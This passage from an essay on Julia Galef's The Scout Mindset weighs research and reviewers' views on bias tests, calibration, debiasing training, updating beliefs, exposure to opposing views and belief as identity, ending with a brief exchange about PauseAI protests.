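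Stanovich and Toplak also point out that a person who is very biased on one topic is not especially likely to be biased on another, while some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. They suggest that bias may depend more on the belief than on the person. This counts against the book's subtitle, which divides people into two types, and against Galef's claim in her TED talk that a scout's temperament predicts good judgement. She doesn't defend the subtitle very hard. She told Harbinger that her editor had rejected her own version, which was about why "some people in some contexts" see "somewhat more clearly on average".

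The same research supports Galef's decision to judge people by their behaviour. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that it is no use asking people on a questionnaire whether they pay attention to contrary evidence, and that researchers have to show them some on a subject they care about and watch what they do. But if bias varies this much by topic, a good record in one area is little evidence of fairness in another. For example, a scientist who has retracted a paper can't count that as evidence of being fair about immigration.

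### Five thought experiments

Galef uses a magician's trick called forcing to explain why bias is hard to see. The magician shows you two cards, wants you to end up with the left one, and asks you to point to one. If you point to the left card, he says it is yours, and if you point to the right card, he says he will take it away. You would spot the trick if you could watch both versions, but you only see one. Likewise, a Democrat who forgives a Democratic politician never sees how he or she would have treated a Republican who did the same thing. Galef's five tests are ways of imagining the version that didn't happen.

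In the **double standard test**, you ask whether you would judge another person or group the same way. The Motte's reviewer thinks the test can mislead. Someone may reasonably judge adultery more harshly in a politician who campaigns on family values, because they object to the hypocrisy as well as the affair.

The **conformity test** asks whether you would still hold a view if other people gave it up. As a child, Galef agreed with her older cousin that a song was the best on the album, and the cousin then said it was actually her least favorite. Barack Obama did something similar when an adviser agreed with him. He would pretend to have changed his mind and ask the adviser to explain why they held the view.

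In the **status quo bias test**, you ask whether you would choose your present situation if you weren't already in it. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, admits he is fond of inches and miles, but doubts that anyone in a metric America would propose switching to them. He also notes that the test doesn't account for the effort of changing. He wouldn't pick the name Scott over a more interesting one, but he doesn't think that justifies the trouble of changing it.

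The **outsider test** is to ask what someone else would do in your place. Intel's exit from memory chips is an example. By 1985, Intel's president, Andy Grove, and its chief executive, Gordon Moore, had spent months discussing what to do about the business that had made the company's name. Grove recalls in his memoir *Only the Paranoid Survive* asking Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board fired them both. Moore answered that the new chief executive would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove then asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves.

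The question removed only Grove and Moore's pride in memory chips and their need to justify years of earlier decisions. The facts of the market stayed the same. Since their answer changed, that pride and need had probably been holding them back. An outsider may also overlook good reasons for staying, such as a promise to a customer, so the next step is to check for any. Grove and Moore evidently found none strong enough.

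The **selective skeptic test** asks how credible you would find a piece of evidence if it supported the other side. Galef used it on the studies she had planned to cite, and it has the best experimental support of the five tests. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Participants told to be fair and unbiased still rated the study that supported their own view as better. The bias disappeared among those told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Spamann's law students also ignored a reminder to be neutral, so following a specific procedure seems to help more than just trying to be fair.

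Alexander cautions that it can be reasonable to believe one report and doubt another from the same witness, because implausible claims need more evidence. He believes a friend who reports a coyote in the California hills, but not if she reports a polar bear. Suppose her report multiplies the odds of either animal being there by 100. If the odds of a coyote were 1 to 9, they rise to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 percent. If the odds of a polar bear were one to a million, they rise only to one to 10,000.

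People can abuse this excuse, since everyone finds the other side's claims implausible. Stanovich suggests that it is reasonable to doubt a surprising study because of earlier evidence, but not because of what one would like to be true. In his example, a professor knows the evidence that intelligence is partly heritable but wishes it weren't. The professor may judge a new study by that evidence, but not by the wish. The selective skeptic test is therefore most useful for judging a study's methods, since a sample of 40 is just as small when the result is welcome.

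All five tests depend on people imagining a situation honestly. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023) gives the example of a child who has just hit another child. Asked whether he would mind being hit the same way, he says no, but he probably hasn't pictured it.

### Judging how sure to be

People who have noticed a bias still have to decide how sure to be. Galef wants them to state their confidence as a percentage and then check it against how often they are right. Calibration is how closely the two match. Someone who is 75 percent sure of each of 20 claims should get about 15 right. If they get only 12, or 60 percent, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

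Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. For the 12 correct claims the gap is 0.25, which squares to 0.0625. For the 8 wrong ones it is 0.75, which squares to 0.5625. The average over all 20 is 0.2625. Saying 60 percent each time would have scored 0.24, and saying 50 percent each time would have scored 0.25, so this person's confidence made their score slightly worse than if they had said 50 percent to everything.

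Good judgement takes more than calibration. Suppose another person judges the same 20 claims, giving 90 percent to ten, of which nine are true, and 30 percent to the other ten, of which three are true. They are perfectly calibrated, like the person who says 60 percent to everything, but their Brier score is better, at 0.15, because they can also tell likely claims from unlikely ones. Short calibration tests are also unreliable. A perfectly calibrated person who is 75 percent sure of each of 20 unrelated claims will get 12 or fewer right about one time in ten through bad luck.

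Many people can't tell whether they are 60 or 90 percent sure of something. Galef's solution draws on the psychologist Robert Kurzban, who compares the mind to a company whose press secretary makes claims and whose board of directors makes bets. To find out what the board thinks, she has people choose between two bets with the same prize.

In Galef's example, you can win $100 either if self-driving cars come to market within a year or if you draw the one grey ball from a bag that also holds three orange ones. If you would rather draw from the bag, you think the cars have less than a 25 percent chance. If you would rather bet on the cars when the bag holds seven orange balls, which makes the chance of drawing the grey one 12.5 percent, your confidence is between 12.5 and 25 percent. If you can't choose between the bets when there are five orange balls, you are about 17 percent sure. Because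 the prizes are equal, how much you like money doesn't affect the choice. The method shows only how sure you are, so you still need to record how your predictions turn out to learn whether that confidence is justified.

Galef uses Mr Spock, the supposedly logical officer in *Star Trek*, as an example of someone who never tracked how often his predictions came true. She searched every series and film transcript she could find for words such as "odds", "probably" and "definitely", and recorded whether each of his predictions was right. According to Marginal Revolution's *How rational was Spock?* (2021), events that Spock called "impossible" happened 83 percent of the time, and the more confident he was, the more often he was wrong.

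The count is lighthearted and gives only weak evidence about reasoning. Five cases out of six would be enough to produce the 83 percent. The scriptwriters also needed the crew to beat the odds, and they had no reason to show Spock's many dull, correct predictions. But the count does show a real fault in Spock's reasoning, which is that he makes very precise predictions and never adjusts that precision, however often he is wrong.

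### Does training last?

Forecasting provides the best evidence that people can learn these skills. In a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a probability training session of less than an hour. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that, over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than the untrained forecasters'. The gain was modest for any one forecaster, but large for such a short session. These volunteers also made many forecasts and saw their scores, which most people never do.

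Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested training that used a single video or computer game to teach people about several biases and let them practise avoiding them. The games reduced bias by roughly a third immediately afterwards and by almost a quarter two or more months later. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) then gave business students a case to solve, without telling them it was connected to the training. Those who had already played the game were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their first hypothesis.

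Galef therefore seems too pessimistic about teaching people about biases, at least when the teaching includes practice and feedback. But neither result shows that training reduces bias about people's deepest convictions, because the students had no stake in the case and few of the forecasters' questions touched on anything sacred to them. Stanovich finds that ability and open-mindedness make little difference to bias about such convictions.

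The evidence on Galef's own workshops is weaker. CFAR surveyed participants before they attended and again about a year later, when they reported greater well-being and emotional stability. The study had no comparison group, and people who have paid for several days of self-improvement have a motive to believe they improved. CFAR also sent surveys to two friends of each participant both times, which is a better check, though the friends may know about the workshop and expect a change.

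Nobody seems to have tested scout mindset directly. In a fair trial, researchers would randomly assign people to read Galef's book or a different one. Several months later, they would show each person good evidence against a belief they cared about and compare how the two groups treated it.

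## What leads people to change their minds, and did reviewers think a book could do it?

Someone who has noticed their own bias and knows roughly how confident to be in a belief may still refuse to give it up. Galef thinks this is largely because being wrong feels humiliating. Much of the last two parts of the book is about making it less painful to be wrong.

### Updating

Galef first argues that people should talk of updating, which means raising or lowering one's confidence in a belief as evidence arrives, rather than of confessing to mistakes. In a passage that Michael Shermer quoted in the Wall Street Journal and Skeptic reproduced, she calls an update "routine" and "the opposite of an overwrought confession of sin". Her role models are the superforecasters, the most accurate volunteers in the forecasting tournaments, who revise their estimates often and by small amounts. Most people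 who turn out to be wrong say they were almost right, but superforecasters ask what they can learn about their method from the error.

Galef took much of this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong. On Two Pages with MBS (2021), a podcast whose guests read from a favourite book, she chose a passage of his about people who think in black and white and must reject every contrary fact, because accepting one would destroy the whole belief. A person who is only 75 percent sure can accept the fact and lower their confidence by a few points. Galef calls each adjustment "emotionally gentle".

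Yudkowsky supports this with a result from probability theory. Before you look at a piece of evidence, the average of where your confidence might end up has to equal where it is now, so evidence can only test a belief if it could lower your confidence as well as raise it. Suppose a manager is 80 percent sure that a job applicant would do well, and asks a former employer for a reference. Good applicants get a warm reference 90 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent of the time. She has an 80 percent chance of getting a warm reference, which would raise her confidence to 90 percent, and a 20 percent chance of getting a cool one, which would lower it to 40. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80).

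Galef's example of someone who broke this rule is Earl Warren, later governor of California, who argued during the Second World War for interning Japanese Americans. She told Mindscape that when someone pointed out that there was no sign of subversion, Warren took this as confirmation that Japanese Americans were hiding their plans. He would surely have counted sabotage against them too, so its absence should have lowered his suspicion at least slightly. The officers who searched Dreyfus's apartment made the same mistake.

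Galef also distinguishes being wrong from having done something wrong. People who formed the best view they could and then learned more have nothing to apologise for, unlike those who shared a sensational article without checking it. She admits to having been careless in that way. When she suspects she is wrong in an argument online, she imagines how she would word a concession. She usually finds the prospect bearable, and reminds herself that people will find her more credible later if they have seen her concede.

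The book's clearest example of someone checking a belief that suited her is Bethany Brookshire, who went through her emails and then corrected her own viral post about "Ms." and "Dr." Astral Codex Ten reports that people mostly received the correction well, which fits Galef's claim that we overestimate how much admitting error hurts us socially. Brookshire made the correction a confession, calling it "I Went Viral. I Was Wrong". A low-key update would have served her readers worse, because a great many of them had already believed the first post.

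### Facts that don't fit

Small updates only work if people give each contrary fact some weight. Galef says we usually explain such facts away one at a time. She advises keeping them in mind as puzzles, even while the old view still seems right overall, because they may add up to a case against it or point to an answer that neither side had considered.

The pastor Joshua Harris took years to change his mind about his own book. At 21 he wrote *I Kissed Dating Goodbye*, which told young Christians to avoid any romance before marriage. Readers later told him that the book had led them into bad marriages or left them ashamed of sex, but he dismissed them as exceptions or haters. Then a sexual abuse scandal broke in his congregation. He came to regret how he had handled it and realised that well-meaning people can do harm. Only then could he take the complaints seriously, and about twenty years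 after writing the book he retracted it.

Suppose Harris had started with a 5 percent suspicion that the book was harmful, and that each complaint was twice as likely if the book was harmful. The odds of 1 to 19 would double with each complaint, so five independent complaints would have brought them to 32 to 19, or about 63 percent. But Harris assumed that any famous book attracts such complaints, whether or not it is harmful. On that assumption, no number of complaints would be evidence of harm. He had to give up the assumption before the complaints could change his mind, and his reason for doing so came from another part of his life.

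Galef told Carroll that her own mind changes in a similar way. Her view stays the same for a long time, then she becomes confused, and sometimes she forms a new view. This is hard to reconcile with the small, steady revisions she recommends. Forecasters can adjust their estimates by a few points at a time because their questions are narrow and soon settled. A belief that supports other beliefs, as Harris's faith in good intentions did, is more likely to stay the same until the person abandons it all at once.

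### Does hearing the other side backfire?

Galef warns that listening to opponents, the usual advice for people worried about echo chambers, can make polarisation worse, and she cites an experiment on Twitter. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. Every day it retweeted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, media outlets and campaign groups on the other side. Participants rated the same ten policy statements before and after.

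The Gospel Coalition's *When Breaking Out of the Echo Chamber Doesn't Stop Polarization* quotes Galef as writing that the conservatives became "dramatically more conservative" and the liberals "slightly more liberal". The Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale. The estimated shift was 0.60 points among those who correctly answered every weekly question about the tweets, but only 53 Republicans did. "Dramatically" therefore fits only the highest estimate. The Democrats' shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Bail and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the shift, and they cautioned that the accounts retweeted prominent partisans, who are more extreme than ordinary voters.

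Galef says that by default people hear from opponents who like to pick fights and from the other side's most popular voices, who often mock and caricature their rivals. She recommends listening instead to people you find reasonable, and to people who share your goals or some of your intellectual assumptions. Quillette's 2021 review mentions her example of Kelsey Piper, an atheist journalist who supports abortion rights and has a close Catholic friend. Piper now understands the case against abortion far better and sympathises with some of its arguments.

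Later experiments make the backfire look like an exception. *Exposure to extremely partisan news from the other political side* (2022) reports an experiment that gave liberals an incentive to read Breitbart and similar sites, and conservatives an incentive to read left-wing ones such as Mother Jones. It found little evidence that either group hardened its views. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) had Fox News viewers watch CNN and found that the viewers learned from it and became more moderate in their attitudes. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the other side made partisans less hostile to each other.

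Breitbart and CNN are the kind of popular outlet that Galef tells readers not to rely on, so these results also weaken her explanation of what went wrong on Twitter, though they don't show that people learn best from such outlets. Her own advice is largely untested. The closest evidence is Stanford Impact Labs' *Deep Dialogue Works*, a report on ten organised conversations, after which people said they liked and understood their opponents better. But the surveys only compared people before and after, and those who attend such events are probably already willing to listen. The goodwill may not last either. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 attempts to reduce hostility between American partisans and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks.

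People may also find opponents "reasonable" only when those opponents nearly agree with them. The Gospel Coalition's columnist applies Galef's advice by suggesting that Christians talk to fellow believers who share their foundational beliefs but differ about capital punishment or health care. Such conversations could change someone's mind about health care, but they don't challenge those foundational beliefs.

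Galef told Carroll she now thinks that two honest, clever people often fail to resolve factual disagreements, because each interprets new evidence in light of what they already believe. Ten years earlier, she would have expected them to resolve most of these disagreements. Carroll gave the example of his own long disagreement about consciousness with the philosopher David Chalmers. He greatly respects Chalmers, but neither has shifted the other's view at all.

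### How a belief becomes an identity

Some beliefs are especially hard to revise because people feel that an attack on the belief is an attack on them. This is common in politics and religion, but in San Francisco, where Galef lived for years, people could feel this way about programming languages. She thinks a belief becomes an identity when people feel embattled or proud because of it. A person who has spent years defending a decision not to have children may feel that a change of mind would prove the critics right. Some people who are optimistic about technology feel that their optimism makes them better people, even though whether technology will improve the world is a factual question. Galef's warning signs that a belief has become an identity include a righteous tone and delight in the other side's humiliation.

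Galef credits the investor Paul Graham, whose essay "Keep Your Identity Small" advises people to take on as few labels as possible. She tried this with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. She ended up explaining that she supported, worked with and agreed with effective altruists but was not one herself, which was awkward and denied the movement a public supporter. She now recommends holding an identity lightly, treating a label as a description of one's views rather than a source of pride to defend. One man she interviewed used to join online arguments whenever someone criticised feminism. He would probably still call himself a feminist if asked, but he now hears the criticism as directed at a set of ideas, some of which may be wrong.

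To check whether people understand a view they oppose, Galef uses the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. Alan Turing had suggested judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. In Caplan's version, you pass if you can state an opposing view so well that its believers take you for one of them. Galef considers it a test of feeling as well as knowledge, because people who despise a view tend to caricature it. She cites a liberal blogger who assured conservatives that they were understood and then described them, in Galef's slightly exaggerated retelling, as wanting the rich to get richer and the poor to die. Failing the test is a bad sign, but passing it proves less, because a skilled debater can imitate the other side perfectly without being any more willing to join it.

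Galef uses the Humane League to answer the worry that people who hold their causes lightly might not fight for them. The animal welfare group used to hold noisy demonstrations outside the homes of scientists who experimented on animals. A new director, David Coman-Hidy, shifted its focus to farm animals, which are far more numerous, and began negotiating with large agricultural companies, which made a series of concessions. Other activists resented the group for dealing with the enemy, which is why Galef thinks the strategy took some detachment. People who want to fight for their side find demonstrations satisfying, and negotiating can feel like betrayal to them even when it helps more animals.

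The League changed its methods but never questioned that animals matter, so its story shows only that committed people can be scouts about tactics. Carroll suggested that the energy for reform often comes from people who identify completely with a cause. Galef granted that many soldiers have changed the world, and said she couldn't prove that scouts do it better. She wanted to refute the claim that scouts can't change the world, and one good example is enough to do that.

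### Pride in being a scout

Galef warns that pride turns beliefs into identities, but she ends the book by asking readers to take pride in being scouts. She reasons that admitting an error hurts now and helps later, so people need an immediate reward for it. Her favourite example comes from Richard Dawkins's student days at Oxford. An elderly zoologist had long taught that the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, was an illusion. Then a visiting American presented strong evidence that it was real. The zoologist walked to the front, shook the visitor's hand and thanked him, saying "I have been wrong these fifteen years," and the audience burst into applause.

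This isn't quite a contradiction. Contrary evidence threatens a partisan's pride because that pride depends on a conclusion. The zoologist took pride in how he treated evidence, so he could give up his theory and still live up to his idea of himself.

People who are proud of being scouts may find it hard to hear that they are being soldiers, and Galef says that almost everyone already believes they are a scout. A commenter on Kling's *Julia Galef watch* warns that members of a "scouts club" can also dismiss any critic as a mere soldier, and so ignore the people who might correct them. The commenter adds that juries learn most from committed advocates on both sides, and that lowering the status of advocates could leave everyone worse informed.

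As a safeguard, Galef makes readers name occasions when they were soldiers themselves. This helps an individual who does it honestly, but it does less for a group that applauds every change of mind, since members may start changing their minds for the applause. Galef also admires firmness. In 2010 a blogger named Luke drew heavy criticism for a post that many readers thought sexist. He published a list of the best arguments against himself and explained why they hadn't persuaded him. Days later he found one that did, and said so, although he expected to alienate his defenders. Galef wrote to tell him how much she admired this, and ten years later they were engaged.

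### What the reviewers thought

Scott Alexander retells that story in his review, the most searching by any of Galef's admirers. He considers the five thought experiments one of the book's "genuinely new ideas", and describes using the same method to catch his own bias. When he read that Harvard was hosting a conference on the risks of home schooling, his first twenty thoughts were about revenge and the university's false neutrality, and he remembered only on the twenty-first that he believes in letting people debate policies he dislikes.

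He is less impressed by the emotional advice, which he sometimes finds "a little facile". In his paraphrase, people who hold false beliefs to feel good should try holding true beliefs and feeling good anyway. Matuschak has a similar doubt about morale. He notes that seeking the truth may be liberating but doesn't give people the same drive as a flattering illusion.

Alexander nevertheless takes one of these passages seriously, where Galef works out how to apologise to a friend and then sees that she should. He thinks it is as much about being a good person as about reasoning well. It reminds him of C. S. Lewis's *The Great Divorce*, in which the damned may leave hell at any time but mostly stay, because leaving would mean admitting they were wrong. He thinks that if clear thinking requires this kind of personal growth, it will be just as difficult, and he doubts that a TED talk can supply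 that growth.

Alexander says the book "goes with peer pressure". Galef presents a series of admirable people who changed their minds, including Harris, Brookshire and Jerry Taylor, a professional climate sceptic who began to doubt his position during a debate and became an environmental activist. She then describes communities that admire such people. Alexander compares this to a theory of psychotherapy in which the therapist's voice gradually replaces the voices of unhealthy acquaintances in the patient's head.

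This description is shrewd but awkward for a book that teaches the conformity test, since a reader who becomes a scout because impressive people are scouts would fail it. But Galef says openly that the people around us shape how we think, and advises choosing them with that in mind. The practical weakness is that a book can stand in for such people only while it is being read. Afterwards the reader goes back to colleagues and relatives who may prefer soldiers, which is presumably why she also recommends online groups such as Reddit's r/changemyview.

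DeBoer thinks *The Scout Mindset* is a good book but "not for me". He compares its tone to that of a patient sixth-grade geography teacher, "5% too chipper and 10% too condescending". More fundamentally, he doubts that anyone can think their way out of bad thinking. Millions of people believe in astrology, and he calls thought experiments "profoundly impotent tools" against that belief. Books about irrationality have multiplied, but he hasn't seen people become more rational. Galef agrees that tools are useless to people who don't want them, so astrology is a harsh test. But that means her book can help only readers who are already willing, and there may not be many.

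Quillette's reviewer, who knows Galef socially, finds the book clear and sensitive but doesn't expect it to reform the average person, and thinks it will do most for those who already aspire to be rational. The reviewer would rename soldier mindset "the human mindset", because for most of prehistory conditions changed so slowly that people did well to follow their ancestors without question. Shermer's review is approving and emphasizes how scouts come to value finding their own errors. The book's British publisher reports that it won the smart thinking category of the Business Book Awards in 2022, so it did find admirers outside Galef's circle, though the award isn't evidence that anyone reasons differently after reading it.

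### Among rationalists and effective altruists

The most favorable responses came from people who already shared Galef's aims. Rob Bensinger, who wrote the *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, calls the book "superb" and ranks it first for recruiting effective altruists, ahead of books about effective altruism, although little of it is about the movement. He predicts that the movement would be doing more good five years later if its recruits started with Galef's book. He still prefers Yudkowsky's writing for future rationalists. Several commenters said they had learned little from the book but would give it to a beginner, especially one put off by the word "rationality".

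DeBoer noticed that Yudkowsky's name is missing from the index and suspected that Galef wanted to avoid exposing newcomers to the rationalist movement's reputation for arrogance. She did acknowledge his influence elsewhere, choosing his work for the podcast Two Pages with MBS and saying it had got her thinking about motivation.

Some sympathetic readers had hoped for scholarship and felt they got journalism, with many stories and only a few small studies. Galef replied that she had planned a more scholarly book, but after months of reading the research on motivated reasoning, she judged most of it poor. She also said the research was not why she believed her thesis, and that books full of social science citations often seem more rigorous than they are.

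Galef's terms have since turned up in an argument about AI. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. In *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, Holly Elmore (2024) complains that effective altruists and rationalists were afraid to join its protests in case persuasion ruined their objectivity. She argues that a map is worthless if nobody acts on it. She says she worked out her group's campaigns as a scout, plans each protest as an officer and attends it as a soldier, and that this hasn't made her think less clearly. One critic replied that other people had scouted just as carefully and concluded that a pause could backfire, for instance by letting China get ahead.

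Galef's book doesn't support the fear Elmore describes, since the Humane League is a campaigning organization. But Elmore may also be too confident that she can switch roles at will, since Spamann's law students failed to when asked.
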